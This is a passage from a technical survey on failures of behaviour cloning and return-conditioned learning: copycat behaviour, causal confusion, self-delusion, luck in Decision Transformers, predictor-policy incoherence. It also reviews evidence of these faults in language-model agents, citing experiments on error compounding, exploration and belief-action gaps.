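The second observation helped plain cloning on five of the six robots, despite the copying. So more information doesn't always make an imitator worse, but here a plain clone gained much less from it than it could have. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the penalty had about ten times the held-out prediction error of plain cloning but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues report that the method did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

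Torne and colleagues do nearly the opposite for diffusion policies, training them to predict their past actions along with future ones. In four real robot tasks that required memory, policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history but without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. With the extra training, they succeeded 70% of the time on average. The two methods correct opposite faults, so a developer has to find out which fault a policy has before choosing a method.

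Other researchers collect more information about the expert's reasons. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games, and trained networks to concentrate on the same parts of the image. This raised scores over plain cloning by 13.0% in the ordinary games, by an average of 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action, and by about 8% in a driving simulator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem, since gaze shows which part of an image mattered but not which past moment did.

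In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask a robot's human teachers to put markers on the relevant objects and describe what they are doing. If a cup always stands beside a bowl, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the teacher is reaching for the cup or for a spot next to the bowl. A marker on the cup shows that the cup is the target. Robots trained this way did better than robots that had to find the relevant features themselves, especially in new versions of the task.

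Swamy and colleagues object that purely offline remedies for copying, including the one by Wen and colleagues, lack strong theoretical guarantees. They prove that, in the problems they study, the learner must interact with the environment to keep its errors from compounding. They therefore doubt that successes in simulation would necessarily carry over to real problems. Their proof concerns experts who know something the learner has to infer during the task, so it applies less when the learner can already see everything that matters.

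### Is it really a causal problem?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures de Haan and colleagues found come from limited data or an unsuitable model, followed by distribution shift, rather than from a causal problem. The learner in those experiments could see every relevant variable, including the previous action, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation, behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy, as long as the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's class of policies can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. With limited data or an unsuitable model, the distribution shift can reinforce itself. For instance, a car that brakes by mistake then has a recent braking action in its input, which makes it more likely to brake again.

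The invented driving log supports this argument. It contains all four combinations of pedestrian and light, and the driver's response depends only on the pedestrian. A learner with enough frames of each kind would find the right rule, but only 20 frames in 10,000 distinguish the two rules.

Real logs can fall much further short of covering every possible history, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) show the consequences with a simulated robot that has to enter a seven-digit password and remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained part of the network to predict this number, which the robot needed to know. The network's predictions improved on new expert runs. But on the robot's own runs, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had apparently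 learned to count from cues that were reliable only when the expert was in control.

Mark and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to reduce the history to a few important frames, such as those in which the robot presses a button. The policy then receives similar input from a clumsy attempt and a smooth one. In four real-world tasks, this raised success rates by 70% relative to the best alternative. The problem is still current, as *Workspace Models* (2026) lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the risks of giving robot policies long histories.

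### Wrong causes and missing causes

Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if there were a hidden cause. A hidden cause distinguishes self-delusion from causal confusion. A model is causally confused when the expert's true reasons are in its input but it relies on something else. Self-delusion occurs when a reason is missing from the log and the model treats its own action as evidence of that reason.

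More varied data can correct causal confusion. Suppose the driving log gains 2,000 frames in which the brake light flashes at random. The policy that follows the light is now wrong in about 1,020 of 12,000 frames, while the policy that looks for pedestrians is wrong in about 120, so training favours the pedestrian policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement usually occurred with a particular background colour. After the researchers identified the demonstrations that caused failures and rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

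The same approach would not help in the handbook task, because records with more varied managers, requests and file names would still omit what was said at the meeting. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about common remedies for distribution shift. They change the situations in which training compares the learner with the expert, but they still train the learner to match the expert's average behaviour given what the learner can see, which is the wrong target if a cause is missing.

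The two faults can produce the same behavior. Suppose a car keeps braking on a clear road because it has just braked. If its camera shows everything the human drivers responded to, the fault is causal confusion. If the drivers also responded to hazards outside the camera's view, their braking was evidence of a hazard, and the car may be treating its own braking as the same kind of evidence. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the brake-light example as the second case, with the road hazard as a hidden confounder.

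In intermediate cases, the learner sees a cause only through noisy measurements, such as a blurred image of the road. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that cloning can be biased in these cases whether it uses the measurements or ignores them. Under certain conditions, the paper's method can recover the right policy from the log alone by treating the measurements as indirect evidence of the true cause. The method cannot help in the handbook task, because no input there gives even noisy information about which version is current.

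## Whether asking for success produces competent action

The inputs discussed so far describe the situation in which the expert acted. If the log includes rewards, a predictor can also learn from the total reward of each episode. Its user can then specify a total reward and ask for the action that would be taken in an episode ending with that total. This method, called return conditioning, seems to offer a way to get a good agent from a log of mixed quality without estimating the value of any action.

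Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned the idea into a method for offline reinforcement learning. They rewrote each record as

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is a situation, a is an action and Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. A transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model as an agent, someone enters the desired total as R₁. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out and subtracts any reward received from the target, and the loop continues.

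Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network of nodes. The training data contains only random walks, with a reward of −1 for each step until the walk reaches its goal. Some walks happen to take a short route from a given node. When the model is prompted with the highest return possible from its current node, it reproduces those steps, and it can find the shortest path even though none of the walks was an attempt to find one.

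Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that the model learns from unlimited data as

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the policy that produced the log and g is the requested return. An action becomes more likely if g followed it more often than average in the log.

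The Decision Transformer did well in early tests. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross a second room, and open a door in the third. Trained on 10,000 records of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Conservative Q-Learning and 1.6% for plain behaviour cloning. Across nine logs from simulated walking and running robots, its average score was 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

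Much of this gain comes from ignoring bad records. In the key task, cloning only the successful episodes worked 95.1% of the time. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025, *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*) moved all the reward in the nine robot logs to the end of each episode and cloned the best 10% of episodes. This method beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine logs, with a smaller network and about a third of the training time. Return conditioning has a clearer advantage when data is scarce. On a small log from the Atari game Pong, Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer scored 106.1 and cloning the top 10% scored 2.5, probably because the weaker episodes helped the Decision Transformer learn how the game works.

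### Luck

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The people in the log chose between them at random.

| Choice | Records with return 10 | Records with return 5 | Records with return 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1 |

Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble. A model given a target of 10 will therefore always gamble and earn 1 on average. Choosing at random, as the people in the log did, earns 3. A larger log would contain more winning and losing gambles, but the model would still gamble every time.

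A target of 5 would solve the problem here, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best reliable return. Even then, the method can fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the log contains both actions equally often, the gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that return 1. A model given a target of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and earn about −0.17 on average.

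Selecting records by their return also changes how the environment appears to behave. In the records that end with a return of 10, the gamble pays out every time. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a logged episode reached the goal does not improve predictions of how the environment responded to each action. A return of 10 fails this test because knowing it raises the probability of a payout from 10% to 100%.

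They add that the problem had not shown up on the usual benchmarks. Atari games and simulated robots respond almost identically each time, so an action sequence that worked once will usually work again.

Their correction, ESPER, replaces each record's return with an average over similar records. One network sorts the records into groups. Training rewards this network when the groups help predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when they help a second network predict the environment's responses. Ideally, the records in the example above would be sorted into one group of sure rewards and one of gambles, both won and lost. The group averages are 5 and 1, so a model that learns from them will take the sure reward when its target is 5.

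Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling game and two board games with random elements. In Connect Four, some of the logged players put every piece in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block it. In the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent had to create a 128 tile. The table shows each method's best average result, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
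|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful, because the paper's text gives that agent's average as at most 0.2. In the game 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning. ESPER improved with more data, but it depends on a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the records happen to be grouped. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also conditions only on what the agent can control, and proves that its policies achieve the returns they are conditioned on.

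*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a simpler correction. It labels each record a success or failure at random, with the probability of success equal to the record's return divided by the maximum return. In the example, the successes would be about 250 of the 500 sure rewards and all 50 winning gambles. A model conditioned on success would then take the sure reward 250 times in 300 and earn 4.33 on average. That is more than the 3 earned by the people in the log, but less than the 5 it would earn by always taking the sure reward.

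### How predictable the environment has to be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's average return can fall below its target:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest probability that an action has an unusual result, α is the smallest share, across starting points, of episodes that achieve the target, and H is the number of steps. The target must also fall by the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer. If the environment is fully predictable and the log contains the best possible return, the agent can achieve that return.

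A little randomness can do a lot of damage if the target is rare. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, but the people in the log chose the better one only 1% of the time. Good choices that worked are then exactly as common as bad choices that got lucky:

0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01

A model conditioned on success will choose each action half the time and succeed in 50% of episodes instead of 99%. The formula allows a shortfall of up to 0.53 from the target of 1, so the actual shortfall of 0.50 is close to the worst case.

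Return conditioning can also fail in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a simulated object moving at random on a plane, with positive reward in a central goal area and negative reward in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal had spent more time in the ring, so the log contained few, if any, episodes with a positive return. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one. Return conditioning labels each action with the total reward that followed it in its own episode, so it generally can't combine a short crossing of the ring from one episode with a long stay at the goal from another, unlike methods that estimate the value of individual steps. *Dichotomy of Control* has the same limitation.

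On standard benchmarks, value-based methods did better than return conditioning on most logs, especially in mazes where the agent had to join parts of different routes. Return conditioning did well on a log of 25 human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, where the behaviour was already good but the data covered few situations.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) also finds that predictability matters for agents that repeatedly act, label their episodes with the results and retrain. It proves that, under certain conditions, these agents become nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In more random environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden change in performance.

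### Expecting the average player's next moves

An action can also look bad in a log because the people who took it usually made mistakes afterwards. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and any sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart loses.

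Suppose the log comes from players who choose at random, so each of the eight sequences is equally common. The expected results for 800 games are as follows.

| First card | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Heart | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The best strategy is to start with a diamond, but only a third of the winners did so. A model conditioned on winning will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it will choose two more diamonds, because no other continuation ever won. The model therefore always wins after opening with a diamond, but it chooses its opening as if it would win only 25% of those games.

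Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, where an agent chooses each action as if the average agent in the log will choose the later ones. The predictions about the random players are correct, and a larger model or more games from the same players would not change them. The error is using these predictions for an agent that plays differently. An agent that makes this error tends to avoid plans that work only if several good actions follow one another.

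The same error would affect interactive resources such as search. If most people in a log ran searches but ignored the results, searching would rarely have led to success. A model conditioned on success could then avoid searching even if it would have used the results well.

### Retraining on the agent's own successes

Douglas and colleagues define an operator G that turns a policy π into the policy conditioned on reward (R = 1):

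G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, R = 1), with all actions chosen by π

In practice, applying G means letting the agent play, then training it on only the games it won. By Bayes' rule, each application multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their success rates under the current policy.

For the random players, an opening diamond succeeds half as often as an opening heart, so the first application changes the odds of a diamond from 1:1 to 1:2. After that, the agent always follows an opening diamond with two more. An opening diamond then succeeds twice as often as a heart, so each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond.

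| Policy | Odds of diamond to heart | Probability of opening with a diamond | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 33% | 67% |
| Retrained once | 1:1 | 50% | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 2:1 | 67% | 83% |
| Retrained three times | 4:1 | 80% | 90% |

The first step makes the best opening rarer but still raises the win rate, because the agent plays much better after a diamond. Russo proves that, with enough data and a perfect fit, conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, provided that the recorded situation includes everything the original policy relied on. (*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, by Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to every method that labels episodes with whatever outcome they reached and then imitates them.)

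Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated applications of G lead to an optimal policy. They assume that:

- the task has a fixed number of steps and finitely many situations and actions;
- the agent sees the full situation;
- the only reward is a success or failure at the end, which depends on the last situation and action;
- the initial policy gives every action some probability in every situation.

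They measure incoherence by how much conditioning on success would still change the policy:

κ(π) = Σ D(G(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))

where the sum runs over all situations and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. As the policy approaches the optimum, κ goes to zero. The theorem doesn't imply that κ falls at every step.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved convergence for an equivalent update in a more general setting. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) adds limits on how many rounds convergence takes. For a single decision, the number grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but it can still be large if the options are similar. In an example by Russo, two actions succeed with probabilities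 0.495 and 0.505, and the initial policy chooses them equally often. One round raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005. The agent would need about 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing the better action 99% of the time.

Brun and Sun also show that the result is optimal only among actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. In practice, retraining can also miss actions that the policy takes only rarely. Suppose the handbook model searches once in a million runs, and succeeds every time it searches but only one time in ten when it doesn't. Each round of exact retraining would multiply the odds of searching by 10, so after six rounds the model would search about half the time. But if each round used 10,000 sampled runs, there would be a 99% chance that the first round contained no searches.

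### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a small transformer that played tic-tac-toe. They first trained it on all 255,168 possible games, labelled with their results. They then conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and fine-tuned the model on these games. They did two rounds of recording and fine-tuning, and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The table gives average results when the model moved first, as it always did in the fine-tuning games.

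| | Score without conditioning | Score conditioned on winning | Measured incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5725 | 0.7125 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.7250 | 0.8225 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.7675 | 0.8325 | 4.63 |

The scores support the prediction that retraining improves play. In theory, the unconditioned model should also play like the previous round's conditioned model, because it was trained on that model's games. After one round the two scores were close, at 0.7250 and 0.7125. After two rounds the unconditioned model scored 0.7675, well below the expected 0.8225, perhaps because 10,000 games were too few to replace what it had learned earlier.

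The experiment doesn't show that reduced incoherence caused the better play. Incoherence fell in the first round but ended slightly higher than it began. As Douglas and colleagues note, this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

Another possible explanation is the initial training data, which listed every possible game and so made immediate losses look rarer than they are against a random opponent. Suppose the opponent has four squares to choose from and could win at once with one of them. That winning move appears in only one game on the list, whereas another move may appear in up to six, because the remaining three squares can be filled in six orders. Fine-tuning on real games would correct this error as well as any incoherence.

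### Choosing a goal as an action

Russo's guarantee fails when the people in the log relied on hidden information. Ortega and colleagues explain the problem by treating the choice of a goal as an action. An expert's success may be evidence about the task, for example that it was easy. A model that conditions on the goal treats a user's request for success as the same evidence, although the request contains no such evidence about the task.

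In the earlier drug example, doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, and the log omitted severity. Of the 1,385 patients who survived, 545 had received the drug, so a model conditioned on survival will give it to 39% of patients, although the drug helps everyone. The model's patients will survive with probability 0.65, slightly less than the 0.66 for a plain clone. Mild cases make up 65% of the survivors but only half of all patients, so conditioning on survival makes the model act as if the next patient were probably a mild case.

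Correcting for luck would not help here. If ESPER grouped these records by treatment, the untreated group would have the higher average. A model that aimed for that average would never give the drug, like the offline learner in the earlier example.

The handbook task has the same structure. Suppose that, in 1,000 records, 800 employees attended the meeting and opened the right file immediately. Of the 200 newcomers, 100 searched and all found the right file, while 100 guessed, of whom 10 were right. Opening a file immediately therefore succeeded in 810 of 900 cases, so conditioning on success raises the probability of searching only from 10% to 11%. Yet an agent that missed the meeting would succeed every time by searching and only one time in ten by guessing.

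## Whether language models show these faults

Language-model agents repeat mistakes, build on false statements and act before looking things up. Self-delusion could cause all of these errors, but so could other faults. A researcher could test for self-delusion specifically by having a model open one of the ten files in the handbook task at random, then asking it how likely that file is to be the current one. The correct answer is one in ten, and a much higher answer would show that the model had taken its own choice as evidence.

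Most experiments on language models measure errors rather than beliefs like this one. Self-delusion can cause such errors only if the model lacks a fact that an expert taking the same action would have known, and its context contains one of its own actions that it could mistake for the expert's.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a long task made of easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

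A model that got each turn right 99% of the time would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

This decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake couldn't by itself make a later turn wrong.

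With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. It did not appear in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

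Self-conditioning resembles self-delusion, but the prompt contains the whole dictionary, so the model has every fact it needs. It could still infer a hidden fact that doesn't exist. For example, it might take a wrong total as a sign that the writer knew of a correction to the dictionary. That inference would make sense only if the errors followed a pattern that a correction could explain.

The model could also infer that the writer makes mistakes. Suppose that 95% of the people who write such sequences get 1% of their answers wrong, and the other 5% get 40% wrong. After seeing three mistakes in ten answers, a reader should be 99% sure that the writer is in the second group, and should put the probability that the next answer is wrong at 40%. A model that didn't treat its own answers as evidence would put it at 3%.

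This inference uses the same formula as self-delusion, with the writer's carelessness as the hidden variable, but it leads to a false belief about the writer instead of the world. It is also self-fulfilling, because a model that predicts a careless writer's next answer and then gives it becomes careless itself. Sinha and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They compare the effect to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and suggest that the model drifts towards an error-prone personality. The experiment fits this explanation better than one about hidden facts, but it doesn't measure what the model infers.

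It is also unclear why the reasoning models were immune. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to succeed rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. Their context also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training mattered. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns.

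Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed agent runs to see whether the problem occurs in more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in about 48% of failures in a text game about household tasks, 33% in simulated online shopping and 20% in a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are rough because they include cases in which an agent misjudged its progress or kept repeating an action, which can happen for many reasons.

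Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted a single error in a simpler task. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned off, received a series of records and had to number each one. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. In 20 further runs, at step 100 or later, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's latest answer. The model kept counting from the false number in all 20 runs, and it was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right numbers within two steps.

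An expert who writes "110" has normally counted 110 records, so the model may have taken its altered answer as evidence of the count. But a model that adds one to the last number would behave the same way without inferring anything. Serval also found that irrelevant text before each message made the count fail in all 20 runs, even with no planted error, so a lost count is poor evidence of self-delusion.

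Hallucinations that build on one another are a closer match. Sinha and colleagues say their result is consistent with *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). A hallucination snowballs when one false statement leads to others that fit it, as when the model in Douglas and colleagues' example guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper. Such cases can meet both conditions for self-delusion, because the model may not know the author and its own guess is in the context. However, people also defend claims they made on poor grounds, and a model that imitates them would produce the same chain of false statements. The model's next actions would be better evidence. If it has a search tool and stops looking for the author once it has written "Maxwell", it is relying on its guess.

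### Looking things up instead of assuming

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) studied how an agent's use of such resources changes with training. The agent worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, including email, payments and a phone. It operates the apps by writing code that can call 457 functions, and it can look up the documentation for each function.

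The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already more than a passive predictor, because its developers had tuned it to follow instructions. Its prompt also contained an example of a successful run. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each attempt according to the share of automatic checks it passed. After training on only 72 tasks, the model completed 71.3% of tasks in the standard test set, up from 39.2%.

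The table shows how its behaviour changed on the training tasks and on separate development tasks. The first three rows give averages per run.

| | Development tasks, before | Development tasks, after | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation look-ups | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| "Assuming" and related words | 0.68 | 0.024 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| "Dummy", which usually marks an invented value | 0.18 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
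| Failed calls on which the agent gave up | 23% | 7.6% | 29% | 4.1% |

On the development tasks, look-ups rose by about 60%, words that express assumptions became about 30 times rarer, and invented placeholder values, such as made-up passwords, became about 6 times rarer. The 30-fold change is the least reliable of these results, because on the training tasks the same words became only about a fifth less common, while the other two changes were similar or larger.

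Some of the early runs look like self-delusion. Given a task about the user's roommates, the starting model wrote that it was assuming the roommates were the user's friends in the payments app. It then treated the two groups as the same without going back to check. In one task, it sent payment reminders to the wrong people. The model lacked a fact and relied on its own earlier guess, so both conditions for self-delusion hold. But it may have stuck to its plan without becoming more confident that the guess was right. After training, it usually looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts instead of guessing.

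An experiment with AppWorld comes closer to the handbook task. AppWorld includes a solution program for each training task, and some of these programs rely on knowledge that an agent could get only by interacting with the apps. In one task, the agent has to read a text message to find out which film recommendations to send, but the person who wrote the program already knew what the message said. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues turned the programs into recorded sessions and fine-tuned the starting model on those sessions. The model's success rate on the standard test set fell from 39.2% to 6.2%.

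The model had learned from authors who didn't need to look things up, and it did badly on tasks where it did need to. The argument about hidden information predicts this, but memorisation also played a part. The data contained only one example per task, and the model learned to solve the training tasks almost perfectly while failing on new ones. Fine-tuning on the starting model's own 1,613 successful attempts raised the success rate to 47.9%. Those attempts contained the look-ups the model had needed, but they also far outnumbered the examples in the first dataset. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of hidden information from that of a small dataset.

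Web agents also benefit from looking further before they answer. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. When the agent said it had finished, the researchers asked it to check again, which let it take more steps and raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Spending the same computation on longer reasoning, or on a vote among several proposed actions, gained less than 3%. Shen and colleagues explain that an extra step can bring in new information, while further thought only reorganises what the agent already has.

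They then trained the agent on its own successful attempts and gradually raised the limit from 10 steps to 30. As the limit rose, the agent searched more and went back to earlier pages more often. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, its success rate rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. A fixed limit of 10 steps gave 59.1%, and a fixed limit of 30 gave only 45.2%, because the agent explored aimlessly.

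Early in this training, when the agent had to find a recipe with certain ratings, it tended to keep returning to the first recipe it had found, which resembles latching. But attempts that succeed within a low step limit contain little exploration, so the agent could have learned this behavior from the training data even if it never mistook its own choice for an expert's.

### Exploring too little

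Some models gather information well in simple settings. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, tested several commercial models on Feature World, a text game with objects that differ in features such as colour and shape. The model isn't told which feature earns a reward, and it has to find a rewarding object by trying one object at a time. It gets only as many tries as an optimal player could need.

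Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the optimal player or came close. When the reward depended on a combination of two features, most models did much worse. GPT-4o was no better than chance with more than seven colours, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal.

Feature World meets both conditions for self-delusion, because the model doesn't know which feature is correct and can see its own earlier choices. A model that mistook its own choices for an expert's would keep picking similar objects, and the best models clearly did not. However, each try gives an unambiguous result, which would soon correct this mistake, so the game is a weak test of self-delusion.

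Sawyer and colleagues also used Alchemy, a harder game in which the player has to work out hidden causal rules over several trials. Most models had trouble improving from one trial to the next. They improved when the researchers told them to summarise their observations at regular intervals, and some could then also relearn the rules after an unannounced change. A model could fail this game because it trusted its early guesses too much or because it lost track of what it had seen, and summaries would help in either case.

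Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, returned to bandits, where the symptoms are easier to tell apart. They gave three Gemma 2 models 50 pulls on machines with ten arms. Even with written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only four arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the arms. They tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls and mostly kept to the one that had given the best rewards so far.

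Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, and it differs from self-delusion. A self-deluded agent may keep pulling an arm that gives no reward, whereas these models followed the rewards but gave too little weight to what they might learn from an untried arm. They did much better when they were made to try every arm at the start.

Schmied and colleagues separately tested whether models repeat actions regardless of reward. They wrote histories of random pulls and repeated the last pull up to 100 times. The smallest model then chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even if that arm gave low rewards, while the largest model did so only 14% of the time. The smallest model's behaviour looks like latching, but the drop with size suggests that self-delusion isn't the cause. Self-delusion should be at least as strong in a larger model, which fits its training data more closely. Schmied and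 colleagues compare the result to the copycat problem described by Wen and colleagues, which doesn't require hidden information.

The models also failed to act on their own calculations. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to calculate each arm's UCB value, a score that favours rarely tried arms, and then pull the arm with the highest value. They report that 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. But in 58% of all decisions, the model calculated correctly and then pulled the best arm among those it had already tried. It calculated correctly and pulled the arm it had identified in only 22%. They call this the knowing-doing gap. Self-delusion doesn't explain the gap, because the model wrote the right conclusion and then acted against it.

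Reinforcement learning reduced these faults but did not remove them. The table shows results for the smallest model. Tic-tac-toe scores range from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten arms tried | 40% | About 52% |
| Choice of the most frequent arm after up to ten repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Tic-tac-toe score against a random opponent | 0.15 | 0.75 |
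| Tic-tac-toe score against an optimal opponent | −0.95 | 0.0 |

An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share of arms tried to 70%, but after many repetitions the model still chose the most frequent arm too often.

A model fine-tuned with supervision on 32,000 recorded runs of the UCB algorithm also lost about as little reward as UCB itself, whether or not the records included written reasoning. Since UCB's records contain no hidden information, this supports the view of Lampinen and colleagues that a model can learn to explore from records, at least on bandits similar to the recorded ones.

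### When nothing is hidden

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a task that meets neither condition for self-delusion. The language model gpt-oss-20b has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid. Before each move, it sees the entire grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier positions or moves, so it can't mistake them for an expert's.

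Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity. They also used its moves to estimate how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by not making the best move according to these beliefs:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The classifiers were less accurate after the reasoning than before it, so the model's beliefs had not become clearer. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to move into it.

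The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The evidence from the moves into walls doesn't depend on these estimates. It shows that a model can have the right information and still act against it, so a bad action alone doesn't show that the model has a false belief.

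The model couldn't see its earlier moves, but it could see its own reasoning, and a further experiment tested how much this text influenced its choices. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

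The model seems to have treated the added sentence as evidence, even though there was no reason behind it. Self-delusion involves the same kind of inference, but this experiment isn't an example of it, because the researchers wrote the sentence and the grid contained everything the model needed to check it.

### Whether a model can recognise its own output

To avoid self-delusion, a model has to distinguish its own actions from an expert's and treat them differently. The evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts. Most scored below a baseline of 90%, and they rarely answered yes. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

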